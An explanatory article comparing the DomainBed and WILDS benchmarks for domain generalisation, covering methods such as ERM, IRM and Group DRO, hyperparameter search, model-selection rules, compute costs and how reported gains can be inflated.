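# DomainBed and WILDS: how two benchmarks compare domain-generalisation methods, and what they show about reported gains

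## Domain generalisation and why its methods are hard to compare

Domain generalisation aims to train a machine-learning model on labelled data from several sources, called domains, so that it predicts well on a domain it has never seen. The domains might be hospitals, cameras or styles of drawing. Models trained in the ordinary way often perform poorly on a new domain. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier to name the animals in photographs from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. It misclassified 19% of new photographs from those ten cameras and 41% of photographs from nine other cameras in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so the new surroundings probably caused most of the extra errors.

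Researchers have proposed training methods for domain generalisation since about 2011, and by 2020 there were more than thirty. Papers now usually compare them using the datasets and rules of two benchmarks from 2020, DomainBed and WILDS. The field needed such rules, and still argues about them, because it is hard to tell how much of a reported gain comes from the method and how much from tuning, chance, a larger pretrained network or access to the test data.

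### The problem and its neighbours

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which introduced DomainBed, defines the problem using $d_{tr}$ training domains. Each domain $d$ supplies a dataset of inputs and labels $(x_i^d, y_i^d)$, drawn independently from that domain's distribution $P(X^d, Y^d)$. The goal is to learn a predictor $f$ that makes few errors on a new domain, $d_{tr}+1$, without using any of its inputs or labels in training. This is possible only if the domains have something in common, so every method assumes, without being able to check in advance, that something stays the same across them (an "invariance") and tries to learn it.

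Domain adaptation is an easier problem than domain generalisation because the algorithm gets inputs from the test domain during training, though in the most common version they are unlabelled. A team adapting a tumour detector to a new hospital could collect slides there and measure how they differ from the old ones. In domain generalisation, the team would get the new hospital's slides only after training.

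In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in the training data, but in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes both this problem and domain generalisation in one notation. The training data are a mixture of domains, $\sum_d q_d^{train} P_d$, and the test data are another mixture, $\sum_d q_d^{test} P_d$. In domain generalisation, no domain has positive weight in both mixtures. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also has positive weight in training, and the usual goal is to do well on the worst domain rather than on average. One example in the paper is a filter for toxic comments that should work equally well on comments mentioning any of eight demographic identities. Some real tasks combine both problems. For instance, a model that reads satellite images may face years it has never seen and regions that were rare in training.

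The kind of shift between domains also varies. *OoDBench+*, a framework summarised in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), separates diversity shift, where test inputs look unlike anything in training, from correlation shift, where a misleading pattern in the training data weakens or reverses at test time. Such a pattern is called a spurious correlation, and the standard illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Beery and colleagues found this failure in a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "Cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "Water" and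 "Beach" and no cow.

Having several training domains may help a method find features that hold in new ones. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies in strength, whereas the shape of a cow stays the same. Pooling the two sets of pictures hides this difference.

### ERM and five alternatives

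Pooling is exactly what the baseline method does. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, puts all the training examples together and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. It is the ordinary way to train a neural network, and it ignores which domain an example came from. Five other methods recur in the results, and all of them start from ERM and change something.

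Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for an internal representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. In practice it adds a penalty to ERM:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \rVert^2.$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, $\Phi$ is the network, and the gradient measures how much that domain's loss would change if the network's output were rescaled. The penalty is zero when the output's current scale is optimal for every domain. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between fitting the data and agreeing across domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that this method depends on the spurious correlation varying between training domains. If cows had stood on grass 90% of the time in both countries, IRM would have had no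 way to identify grass as a spurious cue.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest average loss in any group, rather than the average loss over all training examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed it for neural networks under subpopulation shift, with groups that combine a label and a spurious attribute, such as "waterbird on a land background". In domain generalisation, the groups are the training domains.

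*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). DANN trains a second classifier to guess which domain an example came from, and trains the network's features to make that classifier fail while still predicting the label. The method is motivated by a theorem by Ben-David and co-authors, which bounds the error on a new domain by the sum of the error on the old domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and further terms. One of those terms is small only if some single classifier works on both domains.

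CORAL has the same aim but does not use an adversary. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) adds a penalty on the difference between the covariance matrices of the features in two domains; the versions in both benchmarks also match the means. DANN and CORAL were both developed for domain adaptation, where unlabelled test inputs are available to align against. In domain generalisation they can only align the training domains with one another. Arjovsky and colleagues object to alignment in principle, because the true cause of a label may itself be distributed differently across domains. For example, if one hospital sees more advanced tumours, features with the same distribution at every hospital will have lost real information about the tumours.

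*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) trains a model on blends of two examples. It averages the inputs with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and averages the labels in the same way, so a picture that is 70% cow and 30% camel has the label 0.7 cow, 0.3 camel. A setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the examples blend, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero the method becomes ERM. Zhang and colleagues designed it for ordinary image and speech recognition, while the DomainBed version blends examples from different domains.

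Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods they tested, including Mixup, behave like ERM at some hyperparameter setting, such as a penalty weight of zero. How far a method departs from this baseline therefore depends on the setting chosen.

### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Such settings, chosen before training starts, are called hyperparameters, and they can determine whether a method appears to work. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare (1,387 of 162,770 training examples). With the usual strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With weight decay a thousand times stronger, Group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. Changing this one setting raised Group DRO's measured gain from zero to more than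 45 points over either ERM result.

In ordinary machine learning, the usual way to choose a model's settings is to try many and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, which is held-out data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation no such data exist, because the test domain is by definition unseen. Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, shows the difficulty. It consists of handwritten digits coloured red or blue, each with one of two labels. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, while the colour matches it 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. If the third is the test domain, a model that uses only colour will score about 85% on held-out data from the two training domains and 10% on the test domain. A model that uses only shape will score about 75% in every domain, so validation on the training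 domains will select the colour model.

Holding out each training domain in turn does not help, because colour predicts the label in both. Labelled data from the test domain would show which model is better, but the domain would then no longer be unseen. If the third domain had resembled the other two, relying on colour would have been the right choice. Every tuning rule therefore assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. In 2018, Beery and colleagues had already tried using an extra camera location, kept out of both the training and test sets, to decide when to stop training. WILDS later adopted the same idea.

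Most papers from before 2020 followed no common rule for choosing models and hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred of them and found that some used ad hoc strategies whose behaviour nobody had studied, while others did not say how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data. Of the papers that described a procedure, one suggested tuning on a separate external dataset, another selected models by training loss with the method's own penalty included, and a third's procedure suited only its own algorithm.

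Papers also used different networks. In the first version of their paper, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that most work on two popular datasets, PACS and VLCS, used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, although larger ones of the same family were known to generalise better. On PACS, which asks a model to recognise objects across art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, they list four published methods (MetaReg, SagNet, DMG and DDAIG) with average accuracies between 83.1% and 83.6%. When they ran plain ERM on the same dataset with the same augmentation, accuracy rose from 79.1% with ResNet-18 to 85.5% with the larger ResNet-50. Because this 6.4-point gain is much larger than the 0.5-point spread among the four methods, a ranking that mixes the two networks is weak evidence of which method is better.

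Augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of images, causes a subtler problem because the alterations can imitate the differences between domains. For example, turning photographs grey makes them more like sketches. In Rotated MNIST, each domain shows digits rotated by a different angle, so random rotations would let the model train on images like those in the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore rule them out.

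Even papers that used the same dataset name could use different data. The usual version of Rotated MNIST built all six domains from the same 1,000 digits, so a model tested on digits at 75 degrees had been trained on those digits at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak of test data, and they spread all 70,000 digits across the domains instead. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, though a results table would list both as Rotated MNIST.

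### The two benchmarks

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed at Facebook AI Research. It first appeared in July 2020 with nine methods, and the version at the ICLR conference in 2021 had fourteen. Its code runs every method on seven image datasets with the same networks, the same augmentation and a random search over hyperparameters. A team of 23 led by Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa at Stanford released WILDS later in 2020 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2021. WILDS has ten datasets that cover text, code and molecules as well as images, with fixed splits and a default model for each.

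| Benchmark | Dataset | Task | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Colored MNIST | two-way label from coloured digits | 3 colour–label correlations | 70,000 |
| DomainBed | Rotated MNIST | digits | 6 angles | 70,000 |
| DomainBed | PACS | 7 kinds of object | 4 styles | 9,991 |
| DomainBed | VLCS | 5 kinds of object | 4 photo collections | 10,729 |
| DomainBed | Office-Home | 65 kinds of object | 4 styles | 15,588 |
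| DomainBed | Terra Incognita | 10 animal classes | 4 camera locations | 24,788 |
| DomainBed | DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | 6 styles | 586,575 |
| WILDS | iWildCam2020 | 182 animal species | 323 cameras | 203,029 |
| WILDS | Camelyon17 | tumour in tissue | 5 hospitals | 455,954 |
| WILDS | RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | 51 experimental batches | 125,510 |
| WILDS | OGB-MolPCBA | properties of molecules | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 437,929 |
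| WILDS | GlobalWheat | wheat heads in field images | 47 imaging sessions | 6,515 |
| WILDS | CivilComments (subpopulation shift) | toxic comments | 16 demographic groups | 448,000 |
| WILDS | FMoW (hybrid) | land use from satellite images | 16 years × 5 regions | 523,846 |
| WILDS | PovertyMap (hybrid) | wealth from satellite images | 23 countries × urban or rural | 19,669 |
| WILDS | Amazon (hybrid) | star rating of reviews | 2,586 users | 539,502 |
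| WILDS | Py150 (hybrid) | code completion | 8,421 code repositories | 150,000 |

The number of Amazon users is doubtful. Koh and colleagues give 2,586 in their overview of the datasets, but 5,008 for the training set alone in their description of the Amazon dataset.

DomainBed's datasets have at most six domains each, so a method must work out what stays constant from two to five training domains. Most WILDS datasets have dozens or thousands, though Camelyon17 has only five, each a hospital. The benchmarks also differ in the kinds of shift they test. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose shifts that occur in deployment, arguing that robustness to artificial changes, such as recoloured digits, may not carry over. They kept only datasets on which ordinary training lost a lot of accuracy, so the large losses in WILDS don't show how often a change of domain does harm in general. Gulrajani and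 Lopez-Paz also questioned the standard datasets, asking why a network that has seen only photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons.

The DomainBed and WILDS teams both reported that ERM was hard to beat, even though members of each had co-authored a method that failed to beat it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz of DomainBed had worked on IRM, and Koh and Sagawa of WILDS on Group DRO, so it is hard to read the results as an attack by rivals.

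Both benchmarks are still in use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests its method on DomainBed and on the camera-trap data from WILDS, and *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) cites DomainBed's comparison of tuning rules as its closest precedent. Methods have also proved hard to compare in the newer area of multimodal domain generalisation, which combines several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares nine methods using the same networks, data splits, hyperparameters and selection rules, much as DomainBed did for images six years earlier.

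## How DomainBed samples hyperparameters and repeats trials

DomainBed gives every method, including ERM, twenty random hyperparameter settings for each test domain and applies the same rules for choosing among the results. It then repeats the whole search twice from scratch, so a score in a DomainBed table is an average over three searches, which may have ended on different settings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in this way for the first version of their paper and 58,000 for the ICLR version, which covers more methods. The description below follows the ICLR version.

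### The procedure step by step

For one method and one dataset, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pool all the images of each domain, ignoring any training and test sets that the dataset came with.
2. Shuffle each domain and divide it into a large split with 80% of the images and a small split with 20%.
3. Hide one domain, which becomes the test domain. The others are the training domains.
4. Draw 20 settings of the method's hyperparameters at random.
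5. Train one network with each setting on the large splits of the training domains. At regular checkpoints, record its accuracy on both splits of every domain.
6. Choose one of these networks with a selection rule.
7. Note the chosen network's accuracy on the large split of the hidden domain.
8. Return to step 3 and hide the next domain, until every domain has had its turn. Average the accuracies.
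9. Return to step 2 and do everything twice more, with new splits, new settings and new initial weights. Report the mean of the three averages and its standard error.

On PACS, for example, hiding the sketches leaves art, cartoons and photographs. The networks train on 80% of the images in each of those three domains, and the remaining 20% help to choose among the networks. The final score is the accuracy on 80% of the sketches. Only oracle selection uses the other 20% of the sketches to choose the model. Step 5 also records accuracy on the hidden domain, so anyone who runs the code has test scores for every setting on disk, and only the selection rule keeps those scores from affecting the choice.

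For every dataset except the two based on MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz start with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replace its last layer with a new one for the dataset's classes and train the network further with the Adam optimiser. They freeze the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using averages over a batch of images, because batches from different domains have different averages. They also augment the training images with random crops, horizontal flips and colour changes, and turn 10% of them grey. The MNIST datasets use a small network and no augmentation.

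Every run starts from the same pretrained ResNet-50, so only the last layer gets new random initial weights in each repeat. The repeats therefore cannot measure how much a result depends on that particular pretrained network.

In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat the whole study three times, including the random hyperparameter search, to account for the possibility that one method beats another only because its search got lucky. The error bars therefore include variation from the search. A more common approach, which takes less compute, is to tune a method once and train the winning setting several times with different random seeds, but those error bars reflect only the noise in training.

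With three repeats, these error bars are nearly a fifth smaller than the usual standard errors. The usual formula for a small sample divides by $n-1$ when it estimates the spread. For three repeats with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, it gives a standard error of 5.8, but one of the code's own tests expects the output 20.0 ± 4.7. This test is in the copy of DomainBed's code that Zhang and Zhang (2022) published with *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, after building their own method on top of it. They changed some settings, such as the default network, but the files for running searches and choosing models still carry Facebook's copyright notice.

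The word "trial" has two meanings in this literature. In the paper, a random search has 20 trials, and each is one hyperparameter setting. Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020), the official code repository, describes the same experiment as 3 independent trials of 20 random hyperparameter choices, so a trial is a full repeat of the search. WOODS, a later benchmark with the same design, follows the second usage. Its documentation page *Running a Sweep* counts 20 settings times 3 "trial seeds", or 60 runs, for each combination of method, dataset and test domain. A paper that reports "three trials" may therefore have run three complete searches or tried only three settings.

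### Three rules for choosing a model

Suppose a dataset has four domains, A, B, C and D, and D is hidden. Let $A_1$ be the large split of domain A and $A_2$ its small split, with the same notation for the other domains. Each rule below selects one network, and DomainBed reports that network's accuracy on $D_1$.

| Rule | Networks trained for each setting | Chooses by accuracy on | Checkpoints it may choose |
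|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | one, on $A_1$, $B_1$ and $C_1$ | $A_2$, $B_2$ and $C_2$ | any |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | the same one, and three more that each leave out $A_1$, $B_1$ or $C_1$ | the large split that each extra network left out | any |
| Oracle selection | one, on $A_1$, $B_1$ and $C_1$ | $D_2$ | the last only |

**Training-domain validation** picks the network with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. The paper and the code combine the domains differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe accuracy on the pooled held-out images, so larger domains count for more. The code in Zhang and Zhang's copy takes the unweighted average of the accuracies on each domain.

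Pooling the validation images from all training domains can favour a different network than averaging the accuracies of the separate domains. Suppose one training domain supplies 900 validation images and another supplies 100. Network 1 gets 90% right on the large domain and 50% on the small one, while network 2 gets 88% and 60%. Network 1 has the higher pooled accuracy, 86.0% to 85.2%, but network 2 has the higher average, 74% to 70%.

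**Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains three networks for each setting, one without A, one without B and one without C. It tests each network on the domain left out of its training, which imitates the real task, and averages the three accuracies. The reported network is trained on all three domains with the setting that has the highest average. This rule assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from a wider population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that leaving out two or more domains at a time would need many more runs and would make the number left out another hyperparameter.

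The rule also scores each hyperparameter setting using networks trained on one domain fewer than the final network. Colored MNIST has three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. CORAL and DANN then have no second domain to align with the first, and IRM has no variation between domains to learn from. The rule therefore chooses hyperparameters for these methods from runs in which their main ideas cannot apply.

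**Oracle selection** picks the network with the best accuracy on $D_2$, which comes from the test domain. It can use only the last checkpoint of each run, so it checks accuracy on the test domain once per setting, or 20 times per method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set this limit because a researcher with unrestricted access could train on the test domain, which would make the result meaningless. They also tried limiting the number of test images instead of the number of checks, but the results varied too much. The first version mentions a third possibility from differential privacy, adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it.

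Training-domain and leave-one-domain-out validation can choose any checkpoint, but the oracle can only choose among networks as they stand at the end of training. It can therefore miss an earlier checkpoint that did better on the test domain, so its scores are not a strict upper bound on the other two methods' scores. The first version gives the example of a new dataset with 2,500 training steps and a checkpoint every 300, where training-domain validation would choose among at least 160 candidates and the oracle among 20. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say oracle results may be optimistic, because the choice uses test data, but also pessimistic, because it has fewer candidates. They do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark methods.

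### Who should choose the rule

The paper's first recommendation is that whoever proposes a method should also specify how to select a model for it. Otherwise the method and the selection rule can rest on conflicting assumptions. Training-domain validation, for instance, favours networks that use the patterns IRM tries to remove. On Colored MNIST, a search that follows this rule will tend to discard the settings at which IRM works as intended, because those settings make the network ignore colour.

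Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that a method without a good selection rule can still be a useful research step. They suggest evaluating such a method with oracle selection, and their second recommendation is that researchers should label the results as oracle results and state how they limited access to the test domain. Comparing an oracle-tuned method with a baseline tuned without the oracle is not valid.

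DomainBed only partly follows the first recommendation. It applies the same three selection rules to all fourteen methods, which makes the comparison uniform but tests a method under its inventors' own rule only if that rule is one of the three. The code allows new selection rules, which only have to define how to score a run, but few people seem to have added any. By July 2024, Facebook Research's repository listed 32 method entries, more than twice as many as in the ICLR paper, but still the same three selection rules. Its main results table still dated from October 2020, so it did not cover the newer methods.

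### What the search draws from

Each hyperparameter in step 4 has a default value and a distribution for random draws. The table gives the distributions that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for ERM and the five alternatives described earlier, on the ResNet datasets. $U(a,b)$ stands for a number drawn uniformly between $a$ and $b$.

| Method | Hyperparameter | Default | Search distribution | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
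| All six | learning rate | 0.00005 | $10^{U(-5,-3.5)}$ | 0.00001 to 0.00032 |
| All six | batch size | 32 | $2^{U(3,5.5)}$ | 8 to 45 |
| All six | dropout | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 | |
| All six | weight decay | 0 | $10^{U(-6,-2)}$ | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| IRM | penalty weight $\lambda$ | 100 | $10^{U(-1,5)}$ | 0.1 to 100,000 |
| IRM | warm-up steps for the penalty | 500 | $10^{U(0,4)}$ | 1 to 10,000 |
| Group DRO | step size $\eta$ | 0.01 | $10^{U(-1,1)}$ | 0.1 to 10 |
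| DANN | weight $\lambda$ of the domain classifier | 1 | $10^{U(-2,2)}$ | 0.01 to 100 |
| CORAL | penalty weight $\gamma$ | 1 | $10^{U(-1,1)}$ | 0.1 to 10 |
| Mixup | blending strength $\alpha$ | 0.2 | $10^{U(0,4)}$ | 1 to 10,000 |

The learning rate sets how far the network's weights move at each training step, and dropout is the share of features randomly switched off during training. The paper lists $\gamma$ only for MMD, a close relative of CORAL, but the code uses the same distribution for both. DANN has ten further hyperparameters, including its domain classifier's own learning rate, width and depth.

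Most of the draws are uniform in the exponent, so every tenfold range is equally likely. For example, a weight decay between 0.000001 and 0.00001 is as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01. Uniform draws on the ordinary scale would put about 90% of values between 0.001 and 0.01, so the search would rarely try smaller ones.

DomainBed samples each hyperparameter independently. In Zhang and Zhang's copy of the code, each value depends only on a random seed, the hyperparameter's name and its distribution, so two methods that start from the same seed get the same learning rate and weight decay. This makes their comparison a little fairer, because a lucky draw of the learning rate helps both.

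Some entries in the paper's list are probably wrong. The default step size for Group DRO is 0.01, but the listed range starts at 0.1. The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the method shifts its attention to the domain with the highest loss. Each step multiplies a domain's weight by $e^{\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$. If one domain's loss is higher than another's by 1, a step size of 0.01 raises the first domain's relative weight by about 1% per step, while a step size of 10 multiplies it by about 22,000. Example code in the paper's appendix instead uses $10^{U(-3,-1)}$, or 0.001 to 0.1, and so does Zhang and Zhang's copy. The listed learning rates for the MNIST datasets also exclude the default, which is 0.001. They stop at 0.00032, whereas the code goes up to 0.0032.

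The Mixup entry matters more because the two versions test different methods. With the listed range, $\alpha$ is never below 1, and large values blend every pair of images almost half and half. Zhang and Zhang's copy draws $\alpha$ from $10^{U(-1,-1)}$, which is always 0.1. Most blends are then close to one of the two original images, so training is fairly close to ERM. Interpreting a DomainBed score for Mixup therefore requires checking the code that produced it.

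The benchmark's designers choose the limits of each range, and those limits can determine which method performs better. On the celebrity photographs described earlier, Group DRO's large gain over ERM appeared with weight decay a thousand times stronger than usual, and a search limited to weaker values could have shown no gain. Researchers who set ranges for a well-known dataset probably also know which values have done well on its test domains. Yu (2024) warns in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that test information can still leak through the search space under DomainBed's protocol.

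### How many networks it takes

For one method on PACS, the count without leave-one-domain-out validation is

$$4 \text{ test domains} \times 20 \text{ settings} \times 3 \text{ repeats} = 240 \text{ networks}.$$

Leave-one-domain-out validation needs extra networks trained without the test domain and one other domain. The code halves the number of extra networks by using each one twice. For example, a network trained without art and sketches serves as a validation run both when sketches are the test domain and when art is. PACS has six such pairs of domains, so this adds $6 \times 20 \times 3 = 360$ networks, for a total of 600. In general, a dataset with $n$ domains has $n(n+1)/2$ combinations of one or two held-out domains, and each combination needs 60 networks.

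| Dataset | Domains | Networks per method, one hidden domain | Networks per method, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | 180 | 360 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | 360 | 1,260 |
| VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita | 4 each | 240 each | 600 each |
| DomainNet | 6 | 360 | 1,260 |
| All seven | | 1,860 | 5,280 |

The third selection rule therefore nearly triples the compute needed for the whole benchmark, which gives researchers a practical reason to leave it out. The code has an option to skip it.

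By this count, fourteen methods need 73,920 networks, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 58,000, which is close to the 58,080 needed for eleven methods. The difference is probably due to ARM, VREx and RSC, which Facebook Research's list of methods credits to outside contributors. If those contributors ran their own searches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would have trained networks only for the other eleven methods. Neither the paper nor the repository confirms this.

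Few research groups have the compute to train tens of thousands of networks for one table, and the repository's instructions include an example of a smaller sweep, with five hyperparameter settings and one repeat. On PACS, without the runs that hold out pairs of domains, that means training 20 networks per method instead of 240.

### Whether twenty settings are enough

Suppose the best 10% of all possible settings would be good enough. Each random draw misses that group with probability 0.9, and twenty independent draws all miss it with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. In general, the chance that at least one of $N$ draws lands in the best fraction $q$ of settings is

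$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

| Settings drawn | Best 10% | Best 5% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

If one of the twenty runs uses the default values instead of a random draw, the chance of finding a setting in the best 10% falls only from 88% to 86%. A search of only two settings, however, will usually miss the best 10%.

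Random search is equally likely to reach the best 10% of settings for a method with four hyperparameters and for one with fifteen, because the formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters. This sometimes sufficiently answers the objection that a fixed budget of twenty draws favours simple methods like ERM, but it assumes that the best 10% of settings are about equally good for both methods, and they may not be.

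Suppose ERM works well whenever the learning rate falls in the right third of its range. Each draw then succeeds with probability 1/3, and twenty draws almost certainly include a success. If IRM needs the same learning rates and also a penalty weight in the right one of the six tenfold bands in its range, each draw succeeds with probability 1/18, and twenty draws include a success 68% of the time. If the warm-up must also fall in the right half of its range, that figure drops to 43%, so more than half of all searches would report a poor score for a method that works well at the right setting. The objection is therefore sound for methods that work only in a small part of their search space, which is more likely when a method has many sensitive hyperparameters.

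Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a larger search of 100 settings, but only for ERM on PACS, and report that going beyond 20 did not significantly improve their results. Including the runs that hid pairs of domains, this search required training 3,000 networks. Doing the same for everything in the paper would have required around 290,000.

| Selection rule | Accuracy with 20 settings | Accuracy with 100 settings |
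|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Oracle selection | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Trying five times as many hyperparameter settings made no useful difference with training-domain validation, but it raised the oracle's score by 1.3 points, most clearly on art (86.5% to 89.3%) and not at all on sketches (82.7% both times). The larger search therefore probably produced better networks that training-domain validation did not select. For ERM on PACS, the selection rule seems to limit results more than the number of draws does.

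The check does little to answer the objection. ERM has only four hyperparameters in this search, about as few as any method in the benchmark, so twenty draws are most likely to be enough for it. A convincing test would give 100 draws to IRM or DANN.

One result from the main experiment suggests that such a test might have mattered. On DomainNet, IRM averaged 28.0% accuracy with oracle selection, against 41.3% for ERM. IRM with a weak enough penalty should behave much like ERM, and oracle selection would have picked such a network if the search had produced one that still performed well at the end of training. The search probably seldom did, either because twenty draws were too few or because the smallest penalty weight in the range, 0.1, was still too strong for this dataset. In either case, IRM's low score is partly a result of the search.

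The fixed budget is still defensible. For someone who has a new problem and can do only twenty runs, a method whose good settings are hard to find is a worse choice. DomainBed's scores are good evidence of how a method performs under that limit. They are weaker evidence of how well it could perform with ideal settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz restrict their negative findings to the conditions they tested.

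## How WILDS fixes data splits, default models and model selection

DomainBed gives every method the same hyperparameter search budget on reshuffled data. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues fixed the data splits, metric and network for each dataset. They tuned general settings such as the learning rate once, for ERM, and mostly reused them for the other methods. Scores on the same WILDS dataset therefore come from the same test photographs or molecules, but Koh and colleagues did not tune all their baseline methods equally.

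### What the benchmark fixes

For one method on one dataset, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Load the official training set and the default network.
2. Train the network with one hyperparameter setting. After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), measure the dataset's main metric on the OOD validation set.
3. Keep the epoch with the best validation score. This is early stopping.
4. Do the same for every setting in a fixed grid, and keep the setting whose best epoch scored highest.
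5. Train with the chosen setting using at least three random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the OOD test set.

The OOD validation set holds labelled data from domains that are in neither the training set nor the test set. In Camelyon17, for example, three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the OOD validation data and a fifth supplies the test data. Choosing a model on this set assumes that the test domains differ from the training domains in much the same way as the validation domains do. Building the set also requires knowing the domains, so tuning on it gives ERM a little information about them, even though ERM ignores domains in training. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the effect mild. They found that tuning on the OOD validation set gave test scores similar to or slightly better than tuning on ID data.

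Each dataset has one main metric, which reflects what a user of the model would care about.

| Dataset | Main metric | Final runs |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | macro F1 | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | 10 |
| RxRx1 | average accuracy | 3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | average precision, averaged over 128 laboratory tests | 3 |
| GlobalWheat | detection accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions | 3 |
| CivilComments | accuracy on the worst group | 5 |
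| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region | 3 |
| PovertyMap | correlation with surveyed wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 5 |
| Amazon | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 3 |
| Py150 | accuracy on class and method names | 3 |

The final runs in WILDS, which Koh and colleagues call replicates, usually differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training batches, whereas each DomainBed repeat starts the whole search again. Camelyon17 has ten replicates because its test scores vary so much between seeds. PovertyMap is the only dataset whose splits change between runs. Its five runs are the five folds of a cross-validation, so the spread in their scores also includes differences between splits.

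The default networks are ResNets and DenseNets for images, DistilBERT (a compact language model) for text, a graph isomorphism network for molecules and Faster R-CNN for detecting wheat heads. For the five datasets that test only domain generalisation, Koh and colleagues tuned ERM over the following grids.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates tried | Weight decays tried | Chosen for ERM | Epochs |
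|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 | 0, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.00003 and 0 | 12 |
| Camelyon17 | DenseNet-121, from scratch | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.01 | 5 |
| RxRx1 | ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.001 | 0.0001 and 0.00001 | 90 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | graph isomorphism network | 0.001 only | none | 0.001 | 100 |
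| GlobalWheat | Faster R-CNN, pretrained | 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001 | 0, 0.0001, 0.001 | 0.00001 and 0.001 | 10 |

The RxRx1 grid also included two lengths for a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and the OGB-MolPCBA grid included two dropout rates. The searches were small, with between two and twelve settings each. On Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat, the best weight decay was the largest in the grid, so a larger value might have done better. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a short study of iWildCam and FMoW, reports that minor hyperparameter changes raised the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW.

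### Rules for the leaderboards

Koh and colleagues set up two public leaderboards. The main one is for training algorithms, and they ask its contributors to use the default networks and no external data, so that a better score can be credited to the algorithm. The other is for new architectures and for models pretrained on more data than the defaults. Entries on the main leaderboard may still start from ImageNet weights, as the default network for iWildCam does.

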